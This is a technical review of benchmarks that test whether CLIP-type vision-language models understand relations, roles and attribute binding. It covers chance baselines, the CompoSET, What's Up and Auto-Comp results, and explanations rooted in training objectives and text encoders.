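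Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, give each image an original caption, a foil and a hard positive. For "cutting board next to pan", the foil uses "far from" and the hard positive uses "near". They wrote replacements by hand for 14 common relations and 24 attributes. They also built 28,748 items from ARO's attribute captions, in which the hard positive changes the order of the phrases but keeps each attribute with its object. The full set has 56,191 images, and people were right on 99% of the items they checked.

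For one photograph of brown grass, CLIP gave "brown grass" a score of 0.236, "blue grass" 0.240 and "chestnut grass" 0.249, ranking the false colour above the original caption. A version fine-tuned on hard negatives gave them 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It would pass an ordinary test because it ranked "brown" above "blue", but it ranked the false "blue" above the true "chestnut".

A model gets an item right only if it scores both true captions above the foil. A model that scores at random does this one time in three, compared with one time in two on an ordinary two-caption test, so adding the second true caption (the "hard positive") lowers its accuracy by 16.7 points. Kamath and colleagues report that hard positives lowered CLIP's result, giving the drop as 12.9% in their abstract and 14.9% in their introduction. If these are percentage points, CLIP lost less than a random scorer would, so the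 drop alone is weak evidence against CLIP.

Models fine-tuned on hard negatives lost up to 38.7%, which the stricter rule cannot explain. The loss equals the share of images on which the original caption beats the foil but the reworded one does not:

$$P(A)-P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A\text{ and not }B)$$

A means that the original caption scores higher than the foil, which is a false caption, and B means that the reworded caption does. On more than a third of the images, the worst of these models scored the original caption above the foil but the reworded caption below it. Kamath and colleagues conclude that such training teaches a model to treat any change to a caption as making it false.

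*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second true caption to *SugarCrepe*'s items for the same purpose. As *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) explains, the two true captions share a meaning but differ in wording, while the foil is closer in wording to the first true caption. Word overlap therefore works against the right answer. Delisle and Perona ran both tests (percent correct):

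| Model | *SugarCrepe* | SugarCrepe++ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 13.1 |
| NegCLIP | 83.4 | 67.4 | 16.0 |
| CLoVe | 84.9 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 84.3 | 75.8 | 8.5 |

CLoVe, another CLIP trained with hard negatives, has the highest SugarCrepe score of the 22 models in the rerun and the lowest SugarCrepe++ score. NegCLIP's gain over CLIP shrinks from 4.8 points on SugarCrepe to 1.9 on SugarCrepe++. Delisle and Perona list chance on SugarCrepe++ as 50%, which is right if each item involves one comparison, but chance is 33.3% if both true captions must score higher than the false one.

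### Are some of the tests too harsh?

*Why is Winoground Hard?* argues that *Winoground* tests more than whether a model understands how words are combined. Some items also require common sense, and others depend on small or out-of-focus objects. A model could understand who is doing what and still fail because it can't find the relevant object.

This is a good reason not to treat every failed item as a confusion of roles, but it doesn't explain CLIP's results. Extra difficulty should push a model towards guessing, which would give a group score of 16.7%, but CLIP got 8.0%. People got 85.5% with the same blurred objects. CLIP is also weak on replaced relations and swaps in *SugarCrepe*, which uses ordinary captions of everyday scenes that people almost always get right.

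A more technical objection is that a model may have a language prior, meaning that it prefers some captions whatever the picture shows. This can help it on ARO, because the true caption is usually the more plausible one, but can only hurt it on *Winoground*, as in the invented example of the hug and the handshake.

The simplest correction for a CLIP-type model is to subtract each caption's average score over a set of images:

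$$s'(C,I)=s(C,I)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(C,I_k)$$

K is the number of images in the set. In the invented example, the averages were 0.30 for "hugging" and 0.275 for "shaking hands". After the correction, the hug picture scores 0.010 with "hugging" and −0.005 with "shaking hands", and the handshake picture scores −0.010 with "hugging" and 0.005 with "shaking hands". Each picture now scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes image-to-text.

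The correction also makes the test easier. If the average covers just the two test images, both comparisons reduce to the same condition:

$$s(C_1,I_1)+s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_1,I_2)+s(C_2,I_1)$$

Random scores meet this condition half the time, so chance accuracy on image-to-text matching rises from 25% to 50%. Averaging over other images avoids giving the model information about the test pair.

For a model that writes text, the corresponding score is

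$$\log P(C\mid I)-\alpha\log P(C)$$

The first term is how probable the model finds the caption given the image, and the second is how probable it finds the caption without the image. α sets how much of the correction is applied, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At α = 1, by Bayes' rule, captions are ranked by how probable they make the image.

Correcting for captions would not improve CLIP's text-to-image score on *Winoground*, however. That test compares the scores of different images for the same caption, so subtracting a constant from that caption's scores does not change which image scores higher. CLIP ViT-B/32 would still have a text-to-image score of 10.5%, and its group score could not exceed that. Someone labelling ordinary photographs may also not want the correction, because likely captions, such as "a horse eating grass", are more often correct than unlikely ones, such as "grass eating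 a horse".

### A checklist for reading a relation score

1. Chance level. Random scores pass 50% of two-caption items, 33.3% when two true captions must both beat a foil, 25% in one direction of a two-image test and 16.7% in both.
2. Text-only result. The useful comparison is with the best text-only model on the same items, including models that the test's designers did not use as filters.
3. Items per relation. An average over thousands of items may rest mostly on left and right, with ten or twenty on the action of interest.
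4. Direction tested. Choosing between captions does not show whether the model can choose between images, and a bias towards certain captions affects only the first of these.
5. Whether the foil is false. People should have checked it against the picture. A reworded true caption should beat it too.

CLIP's 69.2% on *SugarCrepe*'s replaced relations is weak evidence about whether it can tell a hug from a handshake. The score is well above the 50% expected by chance, and people checked the foils. But a network trained only on captions scored 74.2%, the 1,406 items include both actions and positions, and the test only has models choose a caption for an image, never an image for a caption.

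## What happens when two pictures differ in only one thing?

Most of the tests so far keep the picture fixed and change the caption, so they can't show whether CLIP's vector for a picture of a hug differs in a useful way from its vector for a picture of the same two people shaking hands. Testing that requires a second picture with the same scenery, because otherwise CLIP may tell the two pictures apart by their scenery.

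### Pairs that differ almost everywhere

Delisle and Perona measured how much the two pictures of a test item usually differ. They scaled both to 512 × 512 pixels, blurred them slightly and counted a pixel as changed if any of its colour values differed by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. In *Winoground*, *BiVLC* and three other sets, about 97% of the pixels changed. *Winoground*'s annotators had searched for each picture separately, and *BiVLC*'s image generator made the second picture from its caption without copying the first.

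Different scenery helps a model only if one caption fits it better than the other. In the rerun, CLIP ViT-B/32 had a group score of 47.2% on *BiVLC* but only 7.5% on *Winoground*, although the pictures in a pair differ about equally in both. The two captions in *Winoground* use the same words, so neither fits one scene much better than the other. Many of *BiVLC*'s captions mention an object that appears in only one of the pictures, and CLIP detects this easily. A high score on *BiVLC* is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises relations, but the 97% figure alone doesn't explain it.

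### How CompoSET keeps the scene the same

*CompoSET*, from October 2026, changes one thing in a picture and leaves the rest alone. Delisle and Perona built it in these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, described a scene with many objects, and an image generator from Google drew it.
2. Claude proposed changes from a list of 16 kinds, such as a different colour, number, position, pose or action.
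3. The generator redrew the scene with an instruction to make only the named change.
4. One of the researchers compared each new picture with the original and discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts, usually because something else had changed too.
5. Claude wrote a short, a medium and a long pair of captions for each accepted pair of pictures. The two captions in a pair differ only in the edited phrase.

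The result is 1,776 edited pictures from 80 scenes, about 22 per scene. On average, an edit changes 8% of the pixels. CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors for a scene and its edited version have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes.

None of the 22 dual encoders in the study beat chance (16.7%) on the group score. SigLIP 2 SO400M came closest with 13.9% (95% interval 12.3% to 15.5%), and CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 4.4%. SigLIP 2 SO400M scored 49.5% on *BiVLC*. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier tests comes from how those tests were designed.

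*CompoSET* and *BiVLC* differ in more than scenery, though. *CompoSET*'s pictures contain about 21 objects each, against six in *BiVLC*, and many of its edits are small, such as a lid that is open instead of closed. A model that misses small details would do badly on them even if it understood relations perfectly. The scores for each kind of edit are therefore more informative than the total.

### A different action, or the same action with the roles exchanged

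Delisle and Perona report results by edit for 14 of the models. The table gives group scores in percent, averaged over the three caption lengths, for the edits most relevant here. Chance is 16.7%.

| Edit | Picture pairs | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 SO400M | Range over 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different action | 101 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 6.9–48.8 |
| Different pose | 104 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 3.8–14.1 |
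| Different object | 101 | 5.9 | 29.7 | 5.0–29.7 |
| Different colour | 206 | 20.4 | 36.2 | 20.4–52.4 |
| Two colours exchanged | 104 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.3–18.6 |
| Different position | 99 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0–0.7 |
| Two roles exchanged | 45 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0–3.0 |

SigLIP 2 SO400M passes about half of the action items, six times as many as CLIP ViT-B/32. Passing an item requires four correct comparisons between two pictures of the same scene, so this is good evidence that the model recognises many actions without help from the background. Both models are dual encoders, so that design doesn't prevent action recognition. The three models that scored above 46% are all large and take pictures 378 or 384 pixels wide, while CLIP ViT-B/32 takes 224, so higher resolution may explain part of the improvement.

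When two participants exchange roles, the improvement disappears. SigLIP 2 SO400M passes 3.0% of these items, and CLIP ViT-B/32 passes none. The amount of visible change cannot explain why models do worse on role edits than on action edits, because both alter between 21% and 31% of the pixels. But a new action needs a new word in the caption, while exchanged roles keep the same words, so the results fit bag-of-words behaviour. The scores for changed and exchanged colours show the same pattern. Only DreamLIP, which was trained on unusually detailed captions, passed more than 6% of the items with exchanged colours.

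Hugging might be harder to recognise than the action score suggests. The examples of actions in the instructions to Claude are mostly things that one person does with an object, such as reading, pouring, sweeping or photographing, and hugging is not among them. A model can recognise sweeping from the broom, but a hug consists mainly of the positions of two bodies, and SigLIP 2 SO400M passed only 13.5% of the pose items. Some of those poses, such as a tilted head, are much subtler than a hug, so the pass rate for hugging could be anywhere between the two scores.

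The role result rests on only 45 picture pairs, each with three sets of captions, so SigLIP 2 SO400M's 3.0% is four passes in 135 attempts. If the sample size is counted as 45, the 95% interval for 3.0% extends to about 13%. Even 13% is below chance, but the interval is far too wide to rank the models by their role scores.

The wording of the captions also complicates the role items. *CompoSET* refers to people only as "a person", and its instructions ask for a feature that distinguishes them, such as the colour of a coat. An item would contrast something like "a person in a red coat handing a cup to a person in a blue coat" with the reverse. A model can fail such an item by confusing who is handing over the cup or who is wearing which coat. Either mistake leads to the wrong picture for someone searching for "the woman in red hugging the man in blue".

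The pictures all come from one image generator, which may draw some actions in a stereotyped way. Only one person reviewed them, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have agreed. Delisle and Perona rechecked 300 pairs with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked at everything it flagged, and found an unintended change in two pairs. Errors that rare couldn't lower a high score on roles to 3.0%.

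### Why the scores fall below chance

A group score of 3%, which looks worse than guessing, could come from a model that prefers the wrong pairing or from one that can hardly tell the two pictures apart, since both would score near zero. Delisle and Perona interpret the equally low scores for exchanged colours as a sign that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but the second explanation would also fit.

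Suppose one picture shows Anna, in red, hugging Ben, who is in blue and stands with his arms at his sides. In the edited picture, Ben is hugging Anna. With invented scores:

| | "red hugs blue" | "blue hugs red" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hugs Ben | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| Ben hugs Anna | 0.299 | 0.291 |

As in the earlier hug and handshake example, the model gives the same caption the higher score for both pictures, so it fails the item. The two correct pairings still have a slightly higher total score than the two incorrect ones, 0.591 compared with 0.589.

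How likely a model is to choose the same caption twice depends on the angle between the two picture vectors. Let x₁ and x₂ be the vectors of the pictures and y₁ and y₂ those of their captions. The image-to-text test then requires

$$x_1\cdot(y_1-y_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad x_2\cdot(y_1-y_2)<0$$

The difference y₁ − y₂ must therefore point towards the first picture and away from the second. Seen in the plane that contains x₁ and x₂, the directions that meet the first condition fill half a circle, and so do the directions that meet the second. If the angle between the pictures is θ, the two half circles overlap in a wedge of exactly θ degrees. A caption difference that points in a random direction falls into this wedge with probability

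$$P(\text{pass image-to-text})=\frac{\theta}{360^\circ}$$

If the captions carry no useful information, a model's chance of matching both pictures correctly is the angle between the two picture vectors divided by 360°. Vectors at right angles give the usual chance level of 25%. An average cosine of 0.986 corresponds to an angle of about 9.6°, so the model would match both pictures correctly on 2.7% of such pairs, get both wrong on another 2.7%, and choose the same caption for both pictures on the remaining 95%. For two unrelated *CompoSET* scenes, with a cosine of 0.609, it would match both correctly 14.6% of the time.

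These percentages are only illustrative, because CLIP's caption vectors don't point in random directions. But 25% and 16.7% are still the wrong baselines for a model that gives near-identical pictures near-identical vectors. If the baseline is about 3%, a score below 16.7% doesn't show that a model favours the wrong answer.

The same rule applies to the text-to-image test, but with the angle between the captions instead of the pictures. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath", in captions of up to five sentences. In the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, the vectors before and after the change had an average cosine of 0.992. Changing a colour instead gave 0.943. These are angles of about 7° and 19°, so changing the relation turned the vector less than half as far as changing the colour. Single-sentence captions would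 probably differ more, because the edit would make up a larger part of the text.

### CLIP's preference for "on" over "under"

Photographs of a mug on a table and under it show which explanation is right for CLIP. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces What's Up, a test that includes such pictures among its 820 photographs of household objects. The researchers kept the camera on a tripod and moved only one object, so each set of four photographs shows the same two things in four arrangements. Half of the test uses "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", and the other half replaces "on" and "under" with "in front of" and "behind". A model gains no advantage by always choosing the usual arrangement, because every set also includes unusual ones.

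With four captions to choose from, CLIP ViT-B/32 was right on 31.0% of the photographs, where chance is 25%. People were right on all 100 that they judged. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often CLIP got both photographs right in a pair with opposite prepositions, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it. Random guessing would do so for 6.3% of pairs. CLIP did so for 0.5% of the pairs in one half of the test and 1.0% in the other. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger version of CLIP in *BindCLIP*, and it got four of 410 pairs right. They explain that a model that always prefers one preposition has to fail on one photograph of every pair.

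Delisle and Perona repeated the test with only the two opposite captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the correct caption for 92.2% of the "on" photographs but only 22.3% of the "under" photographs. It was also correct for 90.7% of the "left of" photographs but only 11.2% of the "right of" photographs. People write about mugs on tables more often than mugs under them, which may explain the preference for "on". But "left of" and "right of" are equally plausible, and CLIP preferred "left of" just as strongly.

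Their percentages also reveal how often CLIP got both photographs wrong, which is what a preference for the wrong pairing would produce. If a and b are the shares of correct choices for the two prepositions and c is the share of pairs with both correct, then

$$\text{share with both wrong}=1-a-b+c$$

For "on" and "under", this is 1 − 0.922 − 0.223 + 0.146, or practically zero. The table gives the results as numbers of pairs.

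| Prepositions | Pairs | Both right | Same caption for both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on / under | 103 | 15 | 88 | 0 |
| left of / right of | 205 | 10 | 189 | 6 |
| in front of / behind | 102 | 4 | 85 | 13 |
| All | 410 | 29 | 362 | 19 |

CLIP gave both photographs the same caption in 88% of the pairs, whereas random scores would do so in half. It got both photographs wrong in 19 pairs, compared with about 103 expected from random scores. The results were similar when CLIP had to choose a photograph for each caption. It assigned both captions to the same photograph in 381 pairs, matched them correctly in 23 and swapped them in six. CLIP scores below chance almost entirely because it hardly reacts to the difference between the photographs, rather than because it prefers the wrong pairing.

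Kamath and colleagues tried to remove the preference by subtracting from each caption's score its average over a separate set of photographs. In the half of the test with "on" and "under", the share of pairs that CLIP ViT-B/32 got right rose from 0.5% to 8.7%, just above the 6.3% expected by chance. In the other half, it rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. Accuracy on single photographs hardly changed. With the preference removed, the scores contained little usable information about position.

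Another experiment in the paper used only the picture vectors. If CLIP represented "on" in the same way for every object, then taking the vector of a mug on a table, subtracting that of a mug under a table and adding that of a bowl under a table should give something close to the vector of a bowl on a table. Among four possible bowl photographs, the right one was closest in only 9% of cases on average over four CLIP models, compared with 25% for choosing at random. Near-identical vectors would produce this result, because the two mug vectors would almost cancel out and leave the bowl under the table, which is a wrong answer.

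The results for colour were very different. When Kamath and colleagues recoloured objects in the photographs, the same arithmetic worked in 61% of cases, and all four models chose the right colour caption every time. CLIP therefore fails when the pictures differ in how things are arranged, not merely because the setup is careful and the objects are unusual.

The wording of the captions also affects the scores. For photographs with one object behind another, two versions of CLIP trained on public web data averaged 52% on captions such as "a mug behind a plate" and its reverse. They averaged 67% when the captions used the pattern "a plate with a mug in the background", so their picture vectors must hold some information about depth that the models don't use when the caption says "behind". Kamath and colleagues found no other spatial word that helped in this way.

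### Scoring the pairing as a whole

Another way to test the wrong-pairing explanation is to ignore individual comparisons and check whether the two correct scores add up to more than the two incorrect ones. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) scored several models this way in *Test-Time Matching*. Random scores would pass half the items, so a model that preferred wrong pairings would score below 50%.

| Model and test | Group score (%) | Correct pairing has the higher total (%) |
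|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, *Winoground* | 7.3 | 60.0 |
| SigLIP B/16, *Winoground* | 10.3 | 67.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ColorSwap | 12.0 | 77.7 |
| SigLIP B/16, ColorSwap | 30.3 | 88.0 |

ColorSwap uses pairs of captions in which the colour words are swapped. All four totals are above 50%, so the models tend to favour the right pairing on both tests, even though three of their group scores are below chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do.

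The new figures are less impressive than they look beside the old ones, because guessing alone would score 50%. If a model identifies the right pairing for a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, CLIP's 60% means that it identifies the right pairing for about 20% of *Winoground*, and SigLIP's 67% means about 34%. The rule also relies on each of two captions belonging to exactly one of two pictures, which users seldom know. Someone with a single photograph of a hug has no second photograph to compare it with, so CLIP's preference for one caption will decide the answer.

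A good test would report both scores. The group score shows whether a model's choices are usable, and the total shows whether its vectors contain any information about the difference. *CompoSET*'s published group scores can't show whether a model's vectors contain information about roles. A model that passes 0% of the role items could have a total that is right half the time, which would mean its vectors contain no such information, or considerably more often, which would mean they contain some.

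### Two objects on a white background

A test can also remove the scenery altogether. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) used an image generator to draw pairs of everyday objects, with one object over, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. Each combination appears once on a plain white background and once in a realistic scene, such as a photography studio, that a language model described. Programs checked that both objects were present and in the right position. In a sample of 400 images, people agreed with the position check between 94% and 98% of the time.

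A model gets one image and chooses between the true caption and one with the objects swapped, such as "a bicycle to the left of a monitor" for "a monitor to the left of a bicycle". Chance is 50%. Both captions use the same preposition, so a fixed preference for "left of" can't affect the result.

On white backgrounds, the 20 dual encoders scored between 53.9% and 59.1%. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored lowest, and SigLIP 2 SO400M reached 58.1%. People chose correctly 97.5% of the time. In realistic scenes, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 61.5%, SigLIP 2 SO400M 76.9% and people 96.0%.

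The improvement also appeared when Sbrolli and colleagues compared only combinations that exist in both versions, so different objects don't explain it. They suggest that a realistic scene provides geometric and semantic cues to the arrangement. If so, some of the 76.9% comes from the surroundings rather than the positions of the two objects. The wording alone doesn't seem to reveal the answer, since a language model without the pictures was right 51.2% of the time. But that is only one language model, and stronger ones found cues in *SugarCrepe* that its filters had missed.

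A harder version adds captions that name the same object twice, such as "a monitor to the left of a monitor". The extra captions hardly lowered the scores on white backgrounds. One of the SigLIP 2 models went from 59.1% with two captions to 59.0% with four, even though chance fell from 50% to 25%, so nearly all of its mistakes were choices of the reversed caption. It could tell which two objects were in the picture but was close to guessing where each one was.

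With three objects in a row on white backgrounds, the best model score was 24.1%, compared with 16.7% for chance and 95.5% for people. Realistic scenes raised the best model score to 41.0%.

*CompoSET* has 45 role exchanges, while *Auto-Comp* has more than 30,000 images just of two objects in realistic scenes, so *Auto-Comp*'s results on position are much more precise. But we can't use them to judge how well models recognise roles between people, because Sbrolli and colleagues left people and animals out of their list of objects.

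## Why would training on image-caption pairs favour objects over roles?

CLIP-type models recognise objects best, actions less well and roles worst. CLIP's loss formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of information, so it can't produce this ranking on its own. Researchers have looked for the cause in what the training objective rewards, what information the captions contain, what the text encoder keeps, and how the models compare image and text vectors.

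### What the objective rewards

The simplest explanation is that CLIP could do well in training without learning roles. Given a picture of a boy hugging a girl, it had to score the correct caption above the 32,767 others in the batch. Most of those describe things like shoes, houses or football matches, so "boy" and "girl" are enough to rule out nearly all of them. Recognising the verb helps if another caption describes a boy and a girl dancing, but recognising who is hugging whom helps only if another describes a girl hugging a boy.

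The pressure to learn roles could be weak, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a picture shows a boy hugging a girl, and one caption in a million describes a girl hugging a boy. About 3.2% of CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs would then contain at least one such reversed caption. In such a batch, a model that ignores roles gives the correct and reversed captions the same score, and if it scores everything else much lower, its loss on the picture is log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over all batches, ignoring roles adds about 0.022 to the loss on that picture. If only one picture in a thousand has a reversed caption this common, the average added loss is about 0.00002 per picture, compared with a loss of 10.4 for a model that has learned nothing. Almost anything else the model could learn would lower the loss by more.

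Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a consequence of this argument. CLIP's training task is a form of retrieval, matching pictures to captions and captions to pictures. If retrieval hardly needs word order, training does little to teach it. They scrambled the captions of two standard datasets, COCO (5,000 test photographs) and Flickr30k (1,000), and measured how well existing models still matched them to the photographs. The table gives text recall at 1, the percentage of photographs for which the top-ranked caption is one of their own. Each photograph has five captions, so guessing would succeed on COCO about once in 5,000 tries.

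| Captions | CLIP, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | BLIP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3 | 78.4 | 81.4 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| All other words shuffled | 41.5 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 58.7 | 69.0 |

CLIP's losses were too large to call marginal, which is how Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe such losses. When they shuffled all the words in COCO captions, CLIP's recall from photograph to caption fell by 16.2 points, or about a third. Its recall from caption to photograph fell by a similar proportion, from 30.1% to 20.5%. BLIP, a model trained partly to write captions, lost about 15% of its recall from photograph to caption.

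So word order affects CLIP's performance, but the drop doesn't show that CLIP uses order to work out roles. A scrambled caption is unlike almost anything in CLIP's training data, and the text encoder may simply handle it badly. Scrambling also breaks up phrases such as "red helmet", which matter for retrieval regardless of who is doing what. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives is closer to a role error, because the caption still has a sentence-like pattern but with the wrong things in each place. For example, "a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes something like "a green ball behind a blue chair". This lowered CLIP's score by 8.3 points, no more than the 8.8 points it lost when the nouns and adjectives stayed put and the small words moved.

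The result is more useful as an upper limit on how much word order contributes to CLIP's recall. CLIP still found the right caption for 34.1% of the photographs when the captions were scrambled, which removes almost all information about order. Order can therefore account for at most a third of its recall on COCO, and probably less, because a model trained on scrambled captions would have learned to cope with them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work that did train models on unordered words and found little harm to zero-shot classification. A model that mostly ignores order can thus do well at CLIP's training task, as the explanation requires. But the experiment tested an already trained model on two collections of everyday photographs, so it doesn't show how much CLIP would have gained during training from being sensitive to roles.

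### A preference for covering the whole picture

The same objective may also explain why CLIP, given a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, tends to choose "purple" as the lemon's colour. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Tang, Yamada et al., 2023) describes this as a "concept association bias". The word "yellow" adds little to "lemon", whereas "purple" accounts for the aubergine, which the caption otherwise leaves out. A model that treats both picture and caption as collections of concepts would prefer the caption that covers more of the picture.

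Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, object to testing CLIP with captions that describe only one object. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, they argue, it is reasonable for CLIP to score "yellow cube" above "yellow sphere", because it was trained to find the caption that best fits the picture's content. They instead compare complete descriptions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube", which both mention every object and colour in the picture.

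Their test more fairly measures whether CLIP can tell which colour belongs to which object. But the bias still matters for image search, because search phrases rarely describe everything in a picture. A search for "a woman in blue" could favour a photograph of a woman in red hugging a man in blue.

### What the captions state

CLIP would also struggle to learn relations if captions seldom stated them. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images. Kamath and colleagues, who made the What's Up photographs of mugs on and under tables, found that common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" occurred in less than 0.2% of its captions, not counting non-spatial uses such as "under $25".

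At a rate of 0.2%, a batch of 32,768 captions would contain about 66 with such a preposition, and all of LAION-2B would contain about four million. That is still a large number of examples, so rarity is probably only part of the problem. Kamath and colleagues also found that the prepositions that do occur are hard to learn from. "Left" can mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the photograph. A ball under a desk looks very different from a ball under water. A reader could also often guess the preposition without seeing the picture, as in a house "above" the water.

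People may leave words for relations out of captions because the relation seems too obvious to mention, too ambiguous, or unimportant in a short description of the whole scene. For a photo of a kitchen, "a cluttered kitchen" is a more natural caption than "a fork to the left of a knife".

The count covers prepositions, and we have no comparable figure for verbs. Even a count of verbs would not show how often captions teach roles. "Couple hugging at the airport" contains a verb but no distinct roles. "Mother hugging her baby" does state the roles, but a model could infer them from the nouns, because captions seldom describe a baby hugging its mother. To teach roles, captions would have to name two participants who could plausibly swap places, and vary which one comes first. Nobody appears to have counted such captions.

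Some evidence suggests that scarcity isn't the whole cause. Kamath and colleagues tried giving captions with prepositions more weight in further training, and fine-tuning models on spatial examples, but neither came close to solving the problem. This isn't a full test, because adjusting a trained model is different from training one on better captions from the start.

An earlier paper, ReCLIP (2022), presented a method for finding the object that a phrase refers to. It tested CLIP on synthetic pictures, found it largely incapable of spatial reasoning, and added separate rules for spatial relations. A shortage of captions describing such relations would explain this result, but so would a fault in either encoder or in how their outputs are compared.

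### What survives in the text vector

CLIP's text encoder has to compress a caption into one vector, and the information about roles could get lost there. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, looked for such losses without using any pictures. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the captions of Conceptual Captions, the set of three million web images, and turned each one into a vector with a frozen text encoder.
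2. They trained T5-large, a language model from Google, to write the original caption given only the vector.
3. They ran the same procedure on 18,100 new sentences with randomly combined nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 couldn't rely on guessing a likely scene.
4. They counted how often the output matched the original sentence exactly.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches for some of the sentence types. SentenceBERT is a text-only model trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings.

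| Example of the sentence type | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0 | 33.0 | 54.0 |
| a cat yawning | 15.4 | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |

For every encoder in the table, T5 recovered captions like "a cat chasing a dog" from the encoder's vectors less often than captions like "a cat and a dog". It did especially badly at recovering positions from CLIP's vectors. Kamath and colleagues conclude that CLIP's text encoder loses much of the information about how things relate.

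The row for "a cat" shows why the percentages shouldn't be read literally. CLIP ViT-B/32 surely distinguishes a cat from a rhino, but T5 reproduced such sentences exactly only 3.0% of the time, partly because it added details, such as turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". A failed match therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. The failures on "a cat chasing a dog" also include sentences with a wrong noun or a different verb, so the 37.2% for ViT-L/14 does not mean that it confuses the roles in the other 62.8%. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, T5 could even introduce a role error itself if it assigns a higher probability to a dog chasing a cat.

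Kamath and colleagues then tested whether the losses affect matching between images and captions, using 600 pairs of COCO photographs with captions that differ in one word. When T5 recovered neither caption, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed the image-to-text test 83% of the time and the text-to-image test 96% of the time. When T5 recovered both, the failure rates were 47% and 59%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the text vector must preserve a relation for matching to succeed, but that preserving it is not enough.

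The "must" is a little strong. Sentences about left and right are hard both to recover from the text vectors and to match to images, so part of the link may come from the kind of sentence rather than from one difficulty causing the other. But the second half of the conclusion is well supported. CLIP still failed about half the items where the text vectors preserved both captions, and the text encoder can't explain those failures unless it stores the information in a form that the comparison can't use.

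In *Lang3DSG*, a study of relations in 3D scans of rooms, Koch, Hermosilla and colleagues (2023) combined 27 subjects, 27 predicates (the words for the relation) and 27 objects into 19,683 phrases. They encoded the phrases with CLIP's text encoder and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The points clustered by subject and, less clearly, by object, but not by predicate.

This fits Garg and Shani's finding that swapping one relation for another barely changes the direction of a caption's vector. But t-SNE, the method used to draw the map, mostly preserves which points are close neighbours. If nouns move a vector a long way and predicates only a little, phrases will group by noun even if each predicate shifts the vector consistently. So the plot is weak evidence that CLIP discards predicates, though it is good evidence that CLIP gives them little weight.

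### Is a single vector enough?

One vector might seem too small to hold a whole scene, but the size alone doesn't prevent it from recording who does what. Suppose a vector has one block of entries for the person who hugs and another for the person being hugged. Let b and g be vectors of length one for "boy" and "girl", at right angles to each other. A picture of a boy hugging a girl becomes (b, g), and so does the correct caption. The reversed caption becomes (g, b). The two dot products are

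$$(b,g)\cdot(b,g)=b\cdot b+g\cdot g=2\qquad (b,g)\cdot(g,b)=b\cdot g+g\cdot b=0$$

so this matcher would tell the two scenes apart perfectly while working exactly as CLIP does, with one vector per input and one dot product.

The trick fails when a scene contains two hugs. If Anna hugs Ben and Carl hugs Dora, the vectors for the two hugs add up to (a + c, b + d), and the sum is the same if Anna hugs Dora and Carl hugs Ben. Telling these scenes apart takes a more elaborate code and more entries, so a vector's size could become a limit in crowded scenes. A photograph of two people hugging doesn't come near that limit.

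Kamath and colleagues trained one T5 model to compress each caption into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and another to rebuild the caption from it. The second model rebuilt 92.9% of the test sentences exactly. The average for CLIP ViT-L/14 was 28.5%. CLIP's vector is smaller, at 768 numbers, but SentenceBERT uses a vector of the same size and reached 41.6%. The T5 vectors did not have to match any pictures, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a CLIP model could keep as much of a caption.

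In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analyse the training objective using a mathematical model in which hidden variables, some of them shared between picture and text, generate every image-caption pair. They assume that the functions from hidden variables to pictures and words are smooth and reversible, and that training uses unlimited pairs. They then prove that some text encoders reach the same optimum as an ideal one but give identical vectors to some captions and their altered versions, such as those with two objects swapped, a relation replaced or a word added.

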